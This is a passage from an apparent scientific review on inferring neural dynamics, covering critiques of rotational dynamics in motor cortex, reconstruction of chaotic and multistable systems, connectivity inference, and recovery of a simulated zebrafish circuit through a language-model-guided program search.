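The example can also imitate the effect of preparation. If each kind of reach multiplies all the signals by its own factor a and shifts them all by its own phase θ, the state starts at the point a(cos θ, sin θ) and circles from there, always in the same direction. A researcher could predict the whole path from the starting state, even though that state does not cause the later activity.

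Ordinary external signals can produce the rotation in unconnected neurons. If each neuron has a time constant of 20 ms and the rotation runs at two cycles per second, its input has to be only 3% larger than its response and arrive about 20 ms earlier. If the neurons are arranged across the cortex in order of phase, the activity is a travelling wave.

The two mechanisms respond differently when something disturbs the activity. In a true rotating circuit, a push along x₁ becomes a deviation along x₂ a quarter of a cycle later, which is 125 ms at this speed. In the unconnected population, the deviation stays along x₁ and decays to 0.2% of its original size after 125 ms.

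### Surrogate data and what they can exclude

Before anyone had made such a disturbance, several researchers asked whether the rotations could be a by-product of simpler features of the recordings. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, simulated neurons that followed hand velocity, each with its own delay, and found that the varied delays were enough to produce rotations.

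Michaels and colleagues tested this explanation against a dynamical one by reassigning each neuron's responses among the kinds of reach while keeping the overall relationships between neurons. The rotations in the recordings depended specifically on the original arrangement, but those in the velocity model did not. The researchers took this as support for the dynamical explanation.

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, developed a more general test. They generated surrogate datasets with the same average and the same covariances across times, neurons and kinds of reach as the recordings, but otherwise as random as possible. Smooth responses and correlated neurons can by themselves make a linear rule fit fairly well, and fitting the rule to the surrogates measures this effect. The rule fitted the real motor cortex data better than the surrogates, so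 these simpler statistics don't explain the result.

But the unconnected population would pass this test too. Its surrogates would stay in the same plane and oscillate at the same frequency, but different reaches could trace ellipses of different shapes, some clockwise and some counterclockwise. Usually no single matrix M would fit them all, whereas one matrix fits the original population perfectly. Passing the surrogate test is therefore good evidence that the rotations are a real regularity across reaches, but not evidence of whether connections or external inputs produce that regularity.

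### Neurons that respond in a fixed order

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) published the harshest criticism, *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*. They reanalyzed 218 neurons from one of the original monkeys and found that the neurons reached their peak rates in roughly the same order for all 108 kinds of reach. When they divided the neurons into early, middle and late groups and plotted the three average rates against one another, the activity followed a curved path even without using jPCA.

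Lebedev and colleagues then simulated 218 neurons, each with a single bump of activity 1 ms later than the previous neuron's. Bump heights were random for every neuron and reach, so the simulation contained nothing specific to motor cortex. At first, jPCA returned noise. It produced circles once the researchers started the whole sequence at 50 ms for half of the reaches and at 200 ms for the other half. When all the neurons responded at the same time, jPCA produced no circles, even with different starting times.

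jPCA found no rotation at first because subtracting the average over reaches removed the part of the sequence that all reaches share, leaving only random differences in height. With two starting times, the subtraction leaves each neuron with the difference between an early and a late bump, and these differences again appear in sequence. A fixed order is therefore not quite enough for jPCA to find a rotation. The reaches must also differ in a way that the whole population shares, such as timing.

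Lebedev and colleagues objected to the subtraction because the rotation equation is supposed to describe firing rates, not deviations from an average. This objection has a good answer if the system is linear. Subtracting the average then removes any input that all the reaches share and keeps the dynamics, as in the residual method. However, while trials of the same type may plausibly receive the same average input, reaches to different targets probably receive different inputs. The subtraction doesn't remove those differences, and jPCA attributes them to M.

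Their last demonstration is less damaging. They used regression to map the recordings onto a figure of eight, and the mapping also worked on reaches left out of the regression. But the regression could use small signals anywhere in the 218 neurons, whereas jPCA searches only the six strongest patterns and includes a measure of how much variance its plane contains.

*Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024), which shares an author with this critique, extends the sequence account by tracing the rotations to waves of activity. However, calling the activity a wave only describes the order in which neurons fire. Connections within the cortex or staggered inputs can both produce a wave, so showing that the rotations are waves would not show what drives them.

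### Feedback from the arm

External signals could rotate because the arm itself has dynamics. Consider a mass on a spring that swings at ω radians per second. Its position p and its velocity divided by ω, written w, obey

```
dp/dt =  ω w
dw/dt = −ω p
```

This is again a pure rotation. If some neurons encode p and others encode w, the population activity rotates even if the neurons have no connections and no memory.

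Kalidindi and colleagues (2021) tested a more realistic version in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*. They trained artificial networks to control a simulated arm using sensory feedback, both to resist pushes and to reach for targets. The networks' activity and the feedback signals both rotated, and the rotations remained when the researchers removed the recurrent connections. When monkeys had to hold a posture while a load moved the arm by about 3 cm, the researchers found rotating activity in motor cortex and also in somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body.

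In this kind of network, the arm is part of the loop, so the flow field can be real but belong to the network and arm together. *Self-configuring feedback loops for sensorimotor control* (2022) points out that an earlier recurrent network reproduced the rotations seen in reaching monkeys without any feedback from the limb. Together, the two kinds of simulation show that neither recurrent connections nor feedback is necessary for the rotations.

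Feedback from the moving arm can't explain the start of the rotation during an ordinary reach, though signals from other brain areas still could. As Churchland and colleagues noted, the rotation begins about 150 ms before peripheral feedback about the movement could affect it, because the hand has yet to move. That covers most of the 200 ms they analyzed. In the posture task, by contrast, the load moves the arm first.

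### Input from the thalamus

The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, relays many of those signals to the cortex. In *Cortical pattern generation during dexterous movement is input-driven*, Sauerbrei and colleagues (2020) silenced the thalamus in mice reaching for food, which disturbed both the cortical activity and the movement at every stage of the reach. If the cortex could generate this activity on its own once preparation had started it, losing the input halfway through should have mattered much less.

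They also used light to stimulate the endings of thalamic axons in the cortex. According to *Revisiting the "Paradox of Stereotaxic Surgery"* (2021), pulses at 4 per second disturbed the paw's path and shrank the path of the neural activity. At 10 per second, the paw oscillated as if with a tremor, and at 40 per second it hardly moved. The two higher rates cut the neural rotation short.

In the same experiment, Sauerbrei and colleagues forced the cortex into an abnormal state, which prevented the reach from starting. When they released it, the cortex sometimes produced the normal reaching pattern immediately, without first passing through the normal starting state. On other trials it did not produce the pattern. They attributed the difference to input from elsewhere.

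These results make it very unlikely that mouse motor cortex generates the pattern on its own. They don't show that the thalamus determines the pattern, because a recurrent circuit may need steady outside excitation to work at all. In simultaneous recordings, thalamic activity and the current state of the cortex both helped predict how cortical activity would change next. Sauerbrei and colleagues concluded that several interacting regions generate the pattern together.

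### Pushing the activity off its path

The best evidence for dynamics in monkeys comes from stimulation. O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, compared three accounts that all fit ordinary reaching activity:

- A reservoir network can produce a great many patterns, so most disturbances should set off complex, lasting responses.
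- In a network with subspace dynamics, only activity in a few special directions shapes what happens next. Disturbances in those directions should last, and others should fade.
- A path-following network is steered by external signals throughout, so every disturbance should fade quickly. The unconnected population is an extreme example.

In two monkeys, O'Shea and colleagues used light to excite neurons for 200 ms at various moments before and during reaches. The light often moved the population state further than the greatest distance between any two states in normal reaching. Yet the displacement vanished soon after the light went off, and the reach did not change. A representative reservoir network instead responded with long-lasting activity.

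The fast recovery also contradicted a standard latent linear model, which was trained on trials without stimulation and predicted that the displacement would fade slowly. The light had pushed activity partly along directions in which it varies a lot during reaching, and in the model, activity along those directions decays slowly. Adding stimulated trials to the training data corrected the prediction, but only for the particular pattern of stimulation in those trials. When O'Shea and colleagues shuffled that pattern across neurons, the model again predicted a slow recovery.

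They then built a balanced network of 1,500 to 2,500 excitatory and inhibitory units. They required the activity in one subspace to depend only on earlier activity in that subspace and on the inputs. The subspace had one dimension for every hundred units. Low-rank weights would meet this requirement automatically, but they aren't necessary, and most of the network kept its random connections. They trained the network only on trials without stimulation. It explained about as much of the ordinary activity as the linear model did and, unlike the linear model, also predicted the fast recovery.

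Two groups of neurons are enough to show why. Let e be the activity of the excitatory group and i that of the inhibitory group, and let both receive the input w(e − i):

```
τ de/dt = −e + w(e − i)
τ di/dt = −i + w(e − i)
```

The difference e − i decays with time constant τ. While it lasts, it drives the sum e + i, which nothing else sustains. If w is 5 and a flash of light raises e by 1, the sum grows to about four times its initial size, then falls below 1% of that initial size within 10τ. Like the strongly linked two-stage chain, this circuit is non-normal. Any input that affects the two groups unequally produces a large shared response, so the shared direction has high variance in recordings but almost no memory. The slow dynamics can lie in other directions, which a random push barely affects. In the full network, a random push is expected to have about a tenth of its length in the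 special subspace.

The light experiments fit path-following equally well, because it also predicts that every push will fade. O'Shea and colleagues therefore stimulated two other monkeys electrically, which visibly deflected the hand in some sessions. The stimulation often drew the states for different reaches toward a common point, and the effect lasted hundreds of milliseconds. Across sessions in primary motor cortex, stronger contraction of these states was associated with larger changes in hand velocity (R² = 0.63).

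Contraction changes activity inside the special subspace, so the researchers could use it to test the fitted dynamics directly. They started from the disturbance remaining at the end of stimulation and used the network's rule to predict how it would evolve over the next 200 ms. In most datasets, the prediction correlated strongly with the recorded recovery. It was also better than the prediction from a scrambled rule that kept the same time constants but assigned them to different patterns. As with the hypothalamus model, successfully predicting the effects of stimulation that was absent from the training data is strong evidence for the fitted flow field.

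The recovery that O'Shea and colleagues observed after disturbing the cortex still doesn't place the dynamics within motor cortex. They say the dynamics probably reflect the cortex and thalamus working together, and the electrical pulses may also have activated the axons that connect the two. Unlike a fixed external signal, a loop through the thalamus would respond to a disturbance of the cortex, so it could recover in the way they observed.

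### Newer evidence about the inputs

Recent studies have given more weight to inputs. Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026), in *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, built networks that combined artificial connections with recorded firing rates. The networks reproduced both the individual neurons' rates and a series of abrupt changes in the population's state during a reach. Schwartz and colleagues attributed those changes to episodes of external input, not to the network's own dynamics. This attribution comes from a fitted model, so it shows only that continuous input could explain reaching activity, and a stimulation experiment could test whether that explanation is correct.

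In *Somatosensory input drives membrane potential dynamics in motor cortex during voluntary limb movement*, Voigt, Rau and colleagues (2026) removed one input by cutting the sensory nerves of the forelimb in mice. They recorded the voltage inside single motor cortex neurons. The mice could still reach, but more slowly. Changes in the overall state of the cortex arose within the brain, while signals from the limb drove activity in motor cortex. At least in mice, then, sensory feedback shapes motor cortex activity but is not essential for movement.

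Churchland and colleagues compared the rotations during reaching with those in a walking monkey, where they expected a rhythm. Kirk, Cai and Sauerbrei (2025), in *Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program*, recorded from motor cortex in mice that stepped over obstacles. Motor cortex tracked the spinal cord's rhythm and used it to time adjustments to the step. A rotation in motor cortex during walking may therefore reflect a rhythm generated in the spinal cord. But signs of preparation persisted after the removal of either touch or vision, so the cortical activity was not just a copy of sensory input.

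### Which claim the rotations support

Taken alone, the rotations support the claim that differences in neural activity between reaches change over time in an orderly way, described by one linear rule across many movements. Tests with permuted and surrogate data make it unlikely that this order arises merely because the responses are smooth and correlated.

The claim that the activity follows a flow field is stronger, because a flow field also covers states that never occur during normal reaches. The stimulation experiments in monkeys support this claim well, although they support low-dimensional dynamics in general more than the particular rotation that jPCA finds. If the thalamus or the arm is part of the system, this flow field describes the whole loop, and a model of the cortex alone would change if the loop were cut.

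The evidence does not support the idea that motor cortex generates the rotation on its own, and in mice the thalamic experiments are strong evidence against it. It is less certain whether monkeys depend on the thalamus to the same degree. A direct test would be to silence the thalamus partway through a monkey's reach and measure how much of the rotation continues in the cortex.

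## Chaotic networks and systems with several attractors

In a chaotic system, unlike most of those described so far, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so even a perfect model soon stops matching a recording. Other systems are predictable but have several attractors, and a recording may visit only one of them. In both cases, comparing a model with the recorded trajectories reveals little about the rest of its flow field.

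### The limits of matching a chaotic trajectory

The Lorenz system, three equations for a simplified form of convection, is the standard example of chaos. A small error in its state grows on average as exp(λt), where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, about 0.906 with the usual parameters. An error of 0.001 therefore reaches size 1 after ln(1,000)/0.906, or about 7.6 time units. Starting with an error a thousand times smaller only doubles this time.

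Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that the mean squared error between predicted and true trajectories can't be used to judge models of chaotic systems. Even if a model has the right equations, rounding errors or a little noise soon make its predictions wrong.

Comparing only short stretches avoids this problem but is a weak test of the model. Over 0.1 time units, an error in the Lorenz system grows on average by less than 10%, so a non-chaotic model in which errors did not grow at all could predict such stretches almost as well.

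### Comparing long-run behavior

Researchers in dynamical systems reconstruction, a field that developed largely outside neuroscience, instead let the fitted model run freely and compare its long-run behavior with that of the true system. They commonly use three measures:

- The distribution of visited states shows how much time the system spends in each part of its state space. One way to compare two distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the values of one to obtain the other. If a one-bit memory spends half its time at −1 and half at +1, but its model always stays at +1, the distance is 1.
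- The power spectrum shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency.
- The largest Lyapunov exponent is the growth rate λ from the Lorenz example.

Each measure misses some errors. A model that passes through the right states at twice the right speed matches the distribution of states perfectly, although all its time constants are wrong by a factor of two. The power spectrum would show this error, but not every error in timing. Suppose three neurons fire in the repeating order 1, 2, 3, and a model has them fire in the order 3, 2, 1. If the firing rates are evenly spaced sine waves, both orders give the same distribution of states, the same power spectrum for each neuron and the same largest Lyapunov exponent (zero). Comparing pairs of present and past states would detect the reversal, and the toolkit of Versteeg and colleagues offers this as an option.

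A positive largest exponent can also occur when activity in the model grows without limit instead of staying on a chaotic attractor. The toolkit therefore estimates all the exponents. Their sum is the average rate at which a small volume of states expands or shrinks. For the Lorenz system it is −13.7, so volumes shrink quickly even though nearby trajectories separate.

### A stable output from an unstable network

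One of the toolkit's five tasks tests models on a network near chaos. The network receives two cues, each either A or B, separated by a delay, and has to report whether they match. Versteeg and colleagues gave the network strong random connections, which put it near chaos, and then trained it on the task. When they slightly changed the trained network's starting state, the difference grew in the full latent state but shrank in the output, and the network still gave the correct answer.

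A system with two variables shows how this can happen. Let p be the output and q the rest of the network:

```
p(t+1) = 0.9 p(t) + 0.001 q(t)
q(t+1) = 1.1 q(t)
```

If a disturbance changes both variables by the same small amount, after 30 steps the change in q is about 17 times its original size, while the change in p is only 13% of its original size, because the initial change in p decays and q adds very little to it. In this linear example the disturbance would eventually dominate the output too, but in a real network firing rates can't grow forever, so the part that reaches the output can stay small.

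A model fitted only to p would have an eigenvalue of about 0.9 and look stable. It would describe the output well but wrongly imply that the whole network recovers from a disturbance. A researcher can discard q without noticing, either by keeping only the activity most closely related to behavior or by averaging over trials, since chaotic activity differs from trial to trial and tends to cancel in the average.

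A fitted model can also represent deterministic but irregular activity as noise. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (Brinkman, Yan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated network of 5,000 spiking neurons with 30 clusters of strongly connected excitatory cells. Groups of clusters switch on and off at seemingly random times, although the network is deterministic once its connections are fixed. Hidden Markov models with a few discrete states nevertheless describe the spikes of small samples of these neurons well. The inferred states are useful summaries, but the models assume that the jumps between them are random.

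### What data from one basin leave open

The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states that lead to it. In the one-bit memory, every positive z leads to +1 and every negative z to −1. Suppose a recording covers only positive values, but covers them perfectly. It would fit all of the following rules equally well:

```
dz/dt = (z − z³) / τ         for z ≥ 0
dz/dt = (z − z³/c²) / τ      for z < 0
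```

The true rule has c = 1. Any other positive c puts the second attractor at −c, and the two halves of the rule still join smoothly at 0. More data from the positive side would not help determine c.

Göring and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under mild conditions, if a system has several attractors and the data cover only some of the basins, infinitely many smooth flow fields have zero error in the sampled basins and substantial error elsewhere. To measure these errors, they compare the long-run behavior of the model and the true system from starting states spread over the whole state space. One of their scores is the share of starting states from which the model ends up in the wrong kind of attractor or in the wrong place. If a model of the one-bit memory sends every state between −2 and 2 to +1, this share is 50%.

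They tested the problem on a Duffing oscillator, this time with stable points at about ±3.16:

```
dx/dt = y
dy/dt = −y/2 + x − x³/10
```

They trained each of three common types of flexible model 50 times on four trajectories from one basin. The models reproduced the training trajectories but generally failed in the other basin. Training on more data from the same basin did not fix this, but training on data from both basins quickly did. The models were therefore flexible enough to represent both attractors.

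Göring and colleagues took 20 recurrent networks that already described both basins of a system with two attractors well and continued training them on data from only one basin. The error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error in the training basin hardly changed. The networks had unlearned the second attractor because they could fit the new data without it. Networks with typical random starting weights also tend to have a single stable point, which biases training toward models with one attractor.

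The field's usual tests would rarely reveal this weakness. Göring and colleagues surveyed 59 papers on reconstruction methods and found only three uses of systems with several attractors.

### When a model can find an attractor it never saw

Strong assumptions can make up for missing data. If a researcher knows that the rule for the one-bit memory is a cubic polynomial, accurate velocities at four positive values of z determine all its coefficients, and therefore the attractor at −1. SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) works similarly, selecting a few terms from a list that the researcher supplies.

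Göring and colleagues prove that SINDy can recover the whole flow field from a single trajectory if its list of candidate terms includes the right ones and the trajectory does not follow certain algebraic curves. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1, so one could add any multiple of it to the equations without changing the fit to a trajectory on that circle. SINDy no longer recovered the whole flow field of the Duffing system when they left the cubic term off the list, and nobody has a complete list of terms for a brain area.

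A flexible model sometimes succeeds without such a list. In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) used reservoir computers, large random networks in which training adjusts only the output weights. They trained one on ten trajectories of the same Duffing system, all ending at the negative stable point. Given the first ten observations of new trajectories, the network correctly predicted a second stable point on the positive side. The method also worked on a magnetic pendulum, whose basins have fractal-like borders.

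This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that a wrong model can fit perfectly but not that training always produces one. The two test systems were also fairly favorable, because all their attractors are fixed points and rotating one basin of the Duffing system by a half-turn gives the other. A fast-moving trajectory can also circle both stable points before settling, so data from one basin may include states close to the other attractor. It is less clear that the method would find an unseen attractor of a different kind, such as an oscillation, and a researcher with recordings from only one basin could not check whether it had.

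### From an attractor in the model to one in the real system

Even if the data cover the whole state space, an attractor in a fitted model may not exist in the real system. Bailon, Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High-Dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space*, give a condition under which an attractor in the model can be used to infer one in the real system. They consider a real system that moves from state x to f(x) in each time step, an encoder E that converts x into a latent state, and a rule g that updates the latent state.

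Their theorem is about attracting blocks. A region N is an attracting block if g moves every state in N, including those on its edge, to the interior of N. Its tolerance is how far the resulting states could be displaced without leaving N. The condition is

```
distance between g(E(x)) and E(f(x))  <  tolerance of N
for every real state x with E(x) in N
```

Suppose N is the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 and g maps it into the interval from 0.8 to 1.2, so the tolerance is 0.3. If the latent rule's one-step error is always less than 0.3, the encoder must also place the real system's next state in N. The real states that the encoder places in N therefore form an attracting block of the real system, and this block contains an attractor.

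However, two attracting blocks in the model don't necessarily mean two real attractors. If the blocks overlap, for instance because one lies inside the other, both may contain the same real attractor. Blocks that don't overlap can't share one, because the encoder can't map one real state into both. The encoder must also map some real states into each block. Otherwise the condition holds trivially, and the model's attractor corresponds to nothing in the real system.

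Bailon and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is usually impossible to check in practice, because it applies to every real state in the region, not just the sampled ones. The theorem is also difficult to apply to neural recordings because it assumes a system without noise or changing inputs, and an encoder that works from the system's full state. Electrodes miss most of that state, and unrecorded neurons can cause a fitted model to have false attractors.

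One of their examples shows why the condition matters. A simulated population with three age groups had two attractors when they analyzed its equations directly, but a learned two-dimensional model had three. The model's errors were too large for the theorem to confirm the third, and it disappeared when they doubled the width of the analysis grid's boxes along one latent dimension. The original grid had been much finer than the model's errors, so the analysis could pick up details that the model could not reproduce accurately.

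In other examples, the model was right even though the condition failed. A model with one latent variable recovered the two stable states of a simulated coral population with 13 age classes. However, the encoder placed the unstable state that lies between them in the region of one of the stable states, so the model misplaced the boundary between them.

Bailon and colleagues also simulated an equation for how the materials in an alloy separate, which has two stable patterns. With three latent variables, their method predicted the wrong final pattern for fewer than 0.1% of 10,000 starting states, although it left about 40% undecided. In all these examples, they trained the models on starting states spread over a broad region, but experimenters can rarely start a brain from such a wide range of states.

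### A decision network recovered from its spikes

A model must also be flexible enough to contain several attractors. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (Tamura and Tanaka, 2026) studies networks that follow a different linear rule in each region of their state space. A linear rule normally has only one fixed point, so a model with Q separate fixed points needs at least Q regions. Such a model would need at least 26 regions to reproduce the 26 fixed points that Sussillo and Barak found in their three-bit memory.

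Tamura and Tanaka found that directly training the smallest network with enough regions often failed. Training a larger network and then merging regions, while keeping the fixed points apart, worked much better. The failure of a small model is therefore weak evidence that a circuit needs complicated dynamics.

*Tree-Structured Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems for Multi-Scale Modeling* (Nassar, Bugallo and colleagues, 2018) arranges regions of the latent space, each with its own linear rule, in a tree. The top of the tree has one rule for the whole space, and each branching divides a region in two. A rule's fixed point is a fixed point of the model only if it lies inside the region where the rule applies. The model has a prior that regions on the same branch have similar rules, so fitting adds detail only where the data support it.

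Brinkman and colleagues show results from this tree-structured model for a simulated decision network, again one with two competing groups of excitatory neurons. Theorists had derived a two-dimensional flow field from the network's full specification alone, with a stable point for each choice and a saddle between them. The model was fitted only to the spikes of a sample of the neurons. At its most detailed level, it had the same three fixed points, and its flow field closely resembled the theoretical one.

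Two other methods gave similar results on simulated decision networks of this kind. *Variational online learning of neural dynamics* (2017) reports three fixed points with the expected relations to one another, although their positions differed from the theory. The flow fields in *Streaming Variational Monte Carlo* (2019) agreed with a theoretical reduction of the network. Because three methods agree, the result is unlikely to depend on the details of any one of them.

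Favorable conditions explain much of this success. Different trials ended at different attractors, so the data covered both basins. Neurons in the same group carry similar signals, so a sample can represent the whole group, whereas a sample from a feedforward chain may miss entire stages. Two latent variables were also enough to describe the decision.

The comparisons mainly concern the number, type and arrangement of fixed points, so they are weaker evidence that the models had the right time constants. Brinkman and colleagues also caution that switching models can produce fixed points at the borders between regions. The theoretical flow field provided an independent check on this in the simulated network.

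## A simulated zebrafish brain and the value of knowing the wiring

A sample of spikes was enough to recover the flow fields of simulated decision networks. The connections between neurons are harder to recover, and methods that infer them can fail even with data from every neuron. Electron microscopes can also map them directly. Recent simulations show how much such a map, called a connectome, helps in fitting a model with the right mechanism.

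### False connections in a fully recorded network

Das and Fiete (2020) tested methods that estimate connections from activity, using simulated networks whose weights they knew. The neurons formed a ring, and each connected to the others with the same "Mexican hat" profile of weights. They kept this architecture and varied only the overall strength of the weights (Medical Xpress, 2020). With weak weights, the network worked like a sensory circuit. Medium weights amplified the sensory signal, and strong weights produced a memory circuit with its own patterns of activity.

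Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) reports that when the weights were strong, a wide range of methods inferred connections between highly correlated neurons that were not connected. This happened with any amount of data, even with access to every neuron, so the cause can't be missing neurons, which gave Qian and colleagues their false attractors. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes the error to a mismatch between the true dynamics and the statistical model, which is inevitable with real data.

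In a simple three-neuron example, neuron 1 sends the same signal, with variance 1, to neurons 2 and 3, which are not connected to each other. Neurons 2 and 3 each add their own noise of variance s², and all activity changes slowly enough that delays don't matter. A regression that predicts neuron 3 from the other two should give neuron 2 a weight of 0, because neurons 2 and 3 vary together only through their shared input from neuron 1.

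Now suppose the regression assumes the wrong response curve for neuron 1 and so misses a share m of the signal's variance. Neuron 2 carries the missing part, so it improves the prediction and gets a weight of

```
false weight = m / (m + s²)
```

With m = 0.1 and s² = 1, neurons 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.5 and the false weight is 0.09. With s² = 0.1, the correlation is 0.91 and the false weight is 0.5. The same small modeling error produces a much larger false weight when neurons share most of their activity, as they do in strongly recurrent networks. More data would only make the estimate of the false weight more precise.

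Das and Fiete suggest briefly suppressing the network with a simple input and sampling its activity soon afterward, while it is still far from its usual state. They found that with enough such data, even simple correlations could give much better estimates of the wiring than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. This is probably because indirect influences have had little time to build up. The input can be crude, so the experimenter doesn't have to control individual neurons.

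Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, found that stimulating other simulated networks made their connections easier to identify but disrupted the circuits' own dynamics. Simeon also found that an estimator that wrongly assumed linear dynamics beat one with the correct nonlinearity in every condition tested, because the simpler assumption acted as regularization.

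*Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how large the errors can be. It used a simulated network of 512 neurons in 64 modules, and both the network and the method differed from Das and Fiete's. The method scores each pair of neurons by how much one's activity helps predict the other's, and keeps the pairs that score above a threshold.

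With the strictest threshold, at best 43% to 53% of the inferred connections were real, depending on the length of the axons. Random guesses would have been right only about 1% to 4% of the time, because that is the share of possible connections that existed. In the networks with the shortest axons, the most lenient threshold found up to 90% of the real connections, but at best 16% of the inferred connections were real.

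Accuracy also depended on the network's state, and was generally highest in states between strong synchrony and activity dominated by noise. The same wiring can therefore yield different inferred maps at different times, so a researcher could mistake a change of state for a change in connections.

### A fish whose circuit is known

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, asked what it takes to recover a more realistic circuit. They used simZFish, an open-source simulation of a larval zebrafish that includes its body, the surrounding water and the neurons that turn visual motion into swimming. Real larvae turn and swim with a moving scene, which helps them hold their position in a current. The simulated fish does the same when shown drifting stripes.

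The fitted models had to predict 36 units: 8 in the early pretectum, which receives signals from the eyes, 24 in the late pretectum, which combines the two eyes' signals, and 4 command units that control swimming and turning. Apart from an extra gate on four late units, the circuit follows these rules:

```
early(t)   = (1 − α) · early(t−1) + α · v(t)
late(t)    = Φ(early(t))
command(t) = (1 − β) · command(t−1) + β · Φ′(late(t))
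```

Here v is the visual signal, and Φ and Φ′ stand for weighted sums passed through an S-shaped curve. Each step lasts 1 ms. At rest α is 0.01, so an early unit has a time constant of about 100 ms. During a swim α drops to 0.002 and the time constant rises to about 500 ms, which reduces the response to visual motion caused by the fish's own movement. The command units have a time constant of about two seconds. The late units' activity depends only on the current activity of the early units.

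Lueckmann and colleagues simulated 400 seconds of activity under four combinations of motion in the two eyes. They used three for fitting and testing and held out the fourth. A model received the visual signals, the swimming state and a starting state, then predicted the next 256 ms of activity by feeding its own predictions back in.

Without the visual signals, even the true circuit predicted worse than a rule that repeated the last observed activity. With v set to zero, an early unit at rest falls to about 8% of its starting value in 256 ms, whereas in the simulated fish the moving stripes kept it active. Anyone who ranked models by prediction error without supplying the input would therefore have rejected the correct mechanism.

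### A search through programs

Lueckmann and colleagues had a large language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write the candidate models as short computer programs. The search began with a program that predicted no change. At each step, an algorithm chose one of the existing programs, and the language model modified it. The algorithm chose the program u with the highest value of

```
R(u) + (c / K) · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to u)
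```

R(u) is the program's rank, from 0 for the worst prediction error to 1 for the best. K is the number of programs so far, and c is a constant. The second term favors programs that the search has rarely tried to improve. The researchers trained each new program on stretches of 32 ms and scored it by its error over 256 ms on validation data from the three familiar conditions. Each search could produce up to 500 programs.

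They ran the search twice. In the unconstrained search, the language model received a description of the task and the data. In the structured search, it also received a yes-or-no map of the connections from the early to the late pretectum, without their signs or strengths. The instructions for the structured search also included how the units divide into groups, which visual signal drives each early unit, and the fact that the late units don't depend on their own past.

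### Accurate predictions from the wrong connections

Lueckmann and colleagues compared the models' connections with the true ones by calculating how much a small change in each unit would alter every unit one step later. They averaged these effects over 11 states with no visual input. All units had the same activity level within a state, and that level ranged from 0 to 1 across states. The connection error is the square root of the summed squared differences from the true circuit.

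In the impulse-response test, the researchers examined how the dynamics unfold over a longer time. They set each of the 36 units to its maximum in turn, with the rest at zero, and then set all the units to their maximum at once. Each time, they let the model run for 256 ms, with the fish either resting or swimming, and compared the result with the true circuit's response.

The table gives results for the best-scoring model from each search and the median of each search's top 50 models. All values except the connection error are average errors on a scale where activity runs from 0 to 1.

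| Error | Best unconstrained | Best structured | Median unconstrained | Median structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| New stimulus | 0.140 | 0.00027 | 0.0083 | 0.00030 |
| Connections | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |
| Push at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Push while swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

On familiar stimuli, the best unconstrained model was off by only 0.005% of the activity range, much less than standard forecasting methods were. But it largely missed the connections from the early to the late pretectum and instead had connections that don't exist in the true circuit, among the late units. When the researchers set every unit to its maximum, the model produced false oscillations and the wrong rates of decay.

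The best structured model recovered which connections from the early to the late pretectum were excitatory and which were inhibitory, along with their relative strengths. It also matched the different rates of decay at rest and during swimming.

A reduced circuit shows how false connections can predict so well. Take one early unit and one late unit that copies it exactly:

```
true:   early(t) = 0.99 · early(t−1) + 0.01 · v(t)
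        late(t)  = early(t)
false:  late(t)  = 0.99 · late(t−1) + 0.01 · v(t)
```

In normal activity the two units are always equal, so both rules for the late unit give the same predictions. But if an experimenter pushes only the late unit, the effect disappears after one step under the true rule, while under the false rule 37% of it remains after 100 ms.

A new visual stimulus would not expose the false rule in this example, because the late unit would still copy the early one. Judging by the table, something similar seems to have happened in the full simulation. The median unconstrained model was off by less than 1% of the activity range on the new stimulus, which would look excellent in a noisy recording. Yet its connection error was nearly as large as that of the best-scoring model. Here the pushes and the connection error separated right from wrong models more reliably than success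 on new stimuli, which Lueckmann and colleagues treat as strong evidence of the right mechanism.

The connection error may partly reflect how a model extrapolates to unusual states, since normal behavior probably never makes all 36 units equally active without visual input. This weakness matters less if the model is meant to predict the effects of stimulation, which can also produce unusual states.

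### How much the map contributed

The instructions for the structured model already stated that the late units lack connections among themselves, so the only discoveries were the signs and relative strengths of the connections on the map and the rules by which activity changes. The winning program enforced the map by multiplying the absent connections by zero, and it used the same basic rule for all eight early units.

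The experiment also doesn't show which piece of information helped most. In the reduced circuit, knowing that the late units have no memory would rule out the false rule even without the map. Searches with only the map, or only the facts about memory, could separate these effects.

The models otherwise had ideal conditions, with noiseless data from all 36 units and every relevant input. Lueckmann and colleagues leave hidden neurons and noisy recordings to future work. They also cite *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, which found that networks with biological constraints predicted the effects of stimulating neurons with light more robustly than generic ones.

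### Known connections, unknown cells

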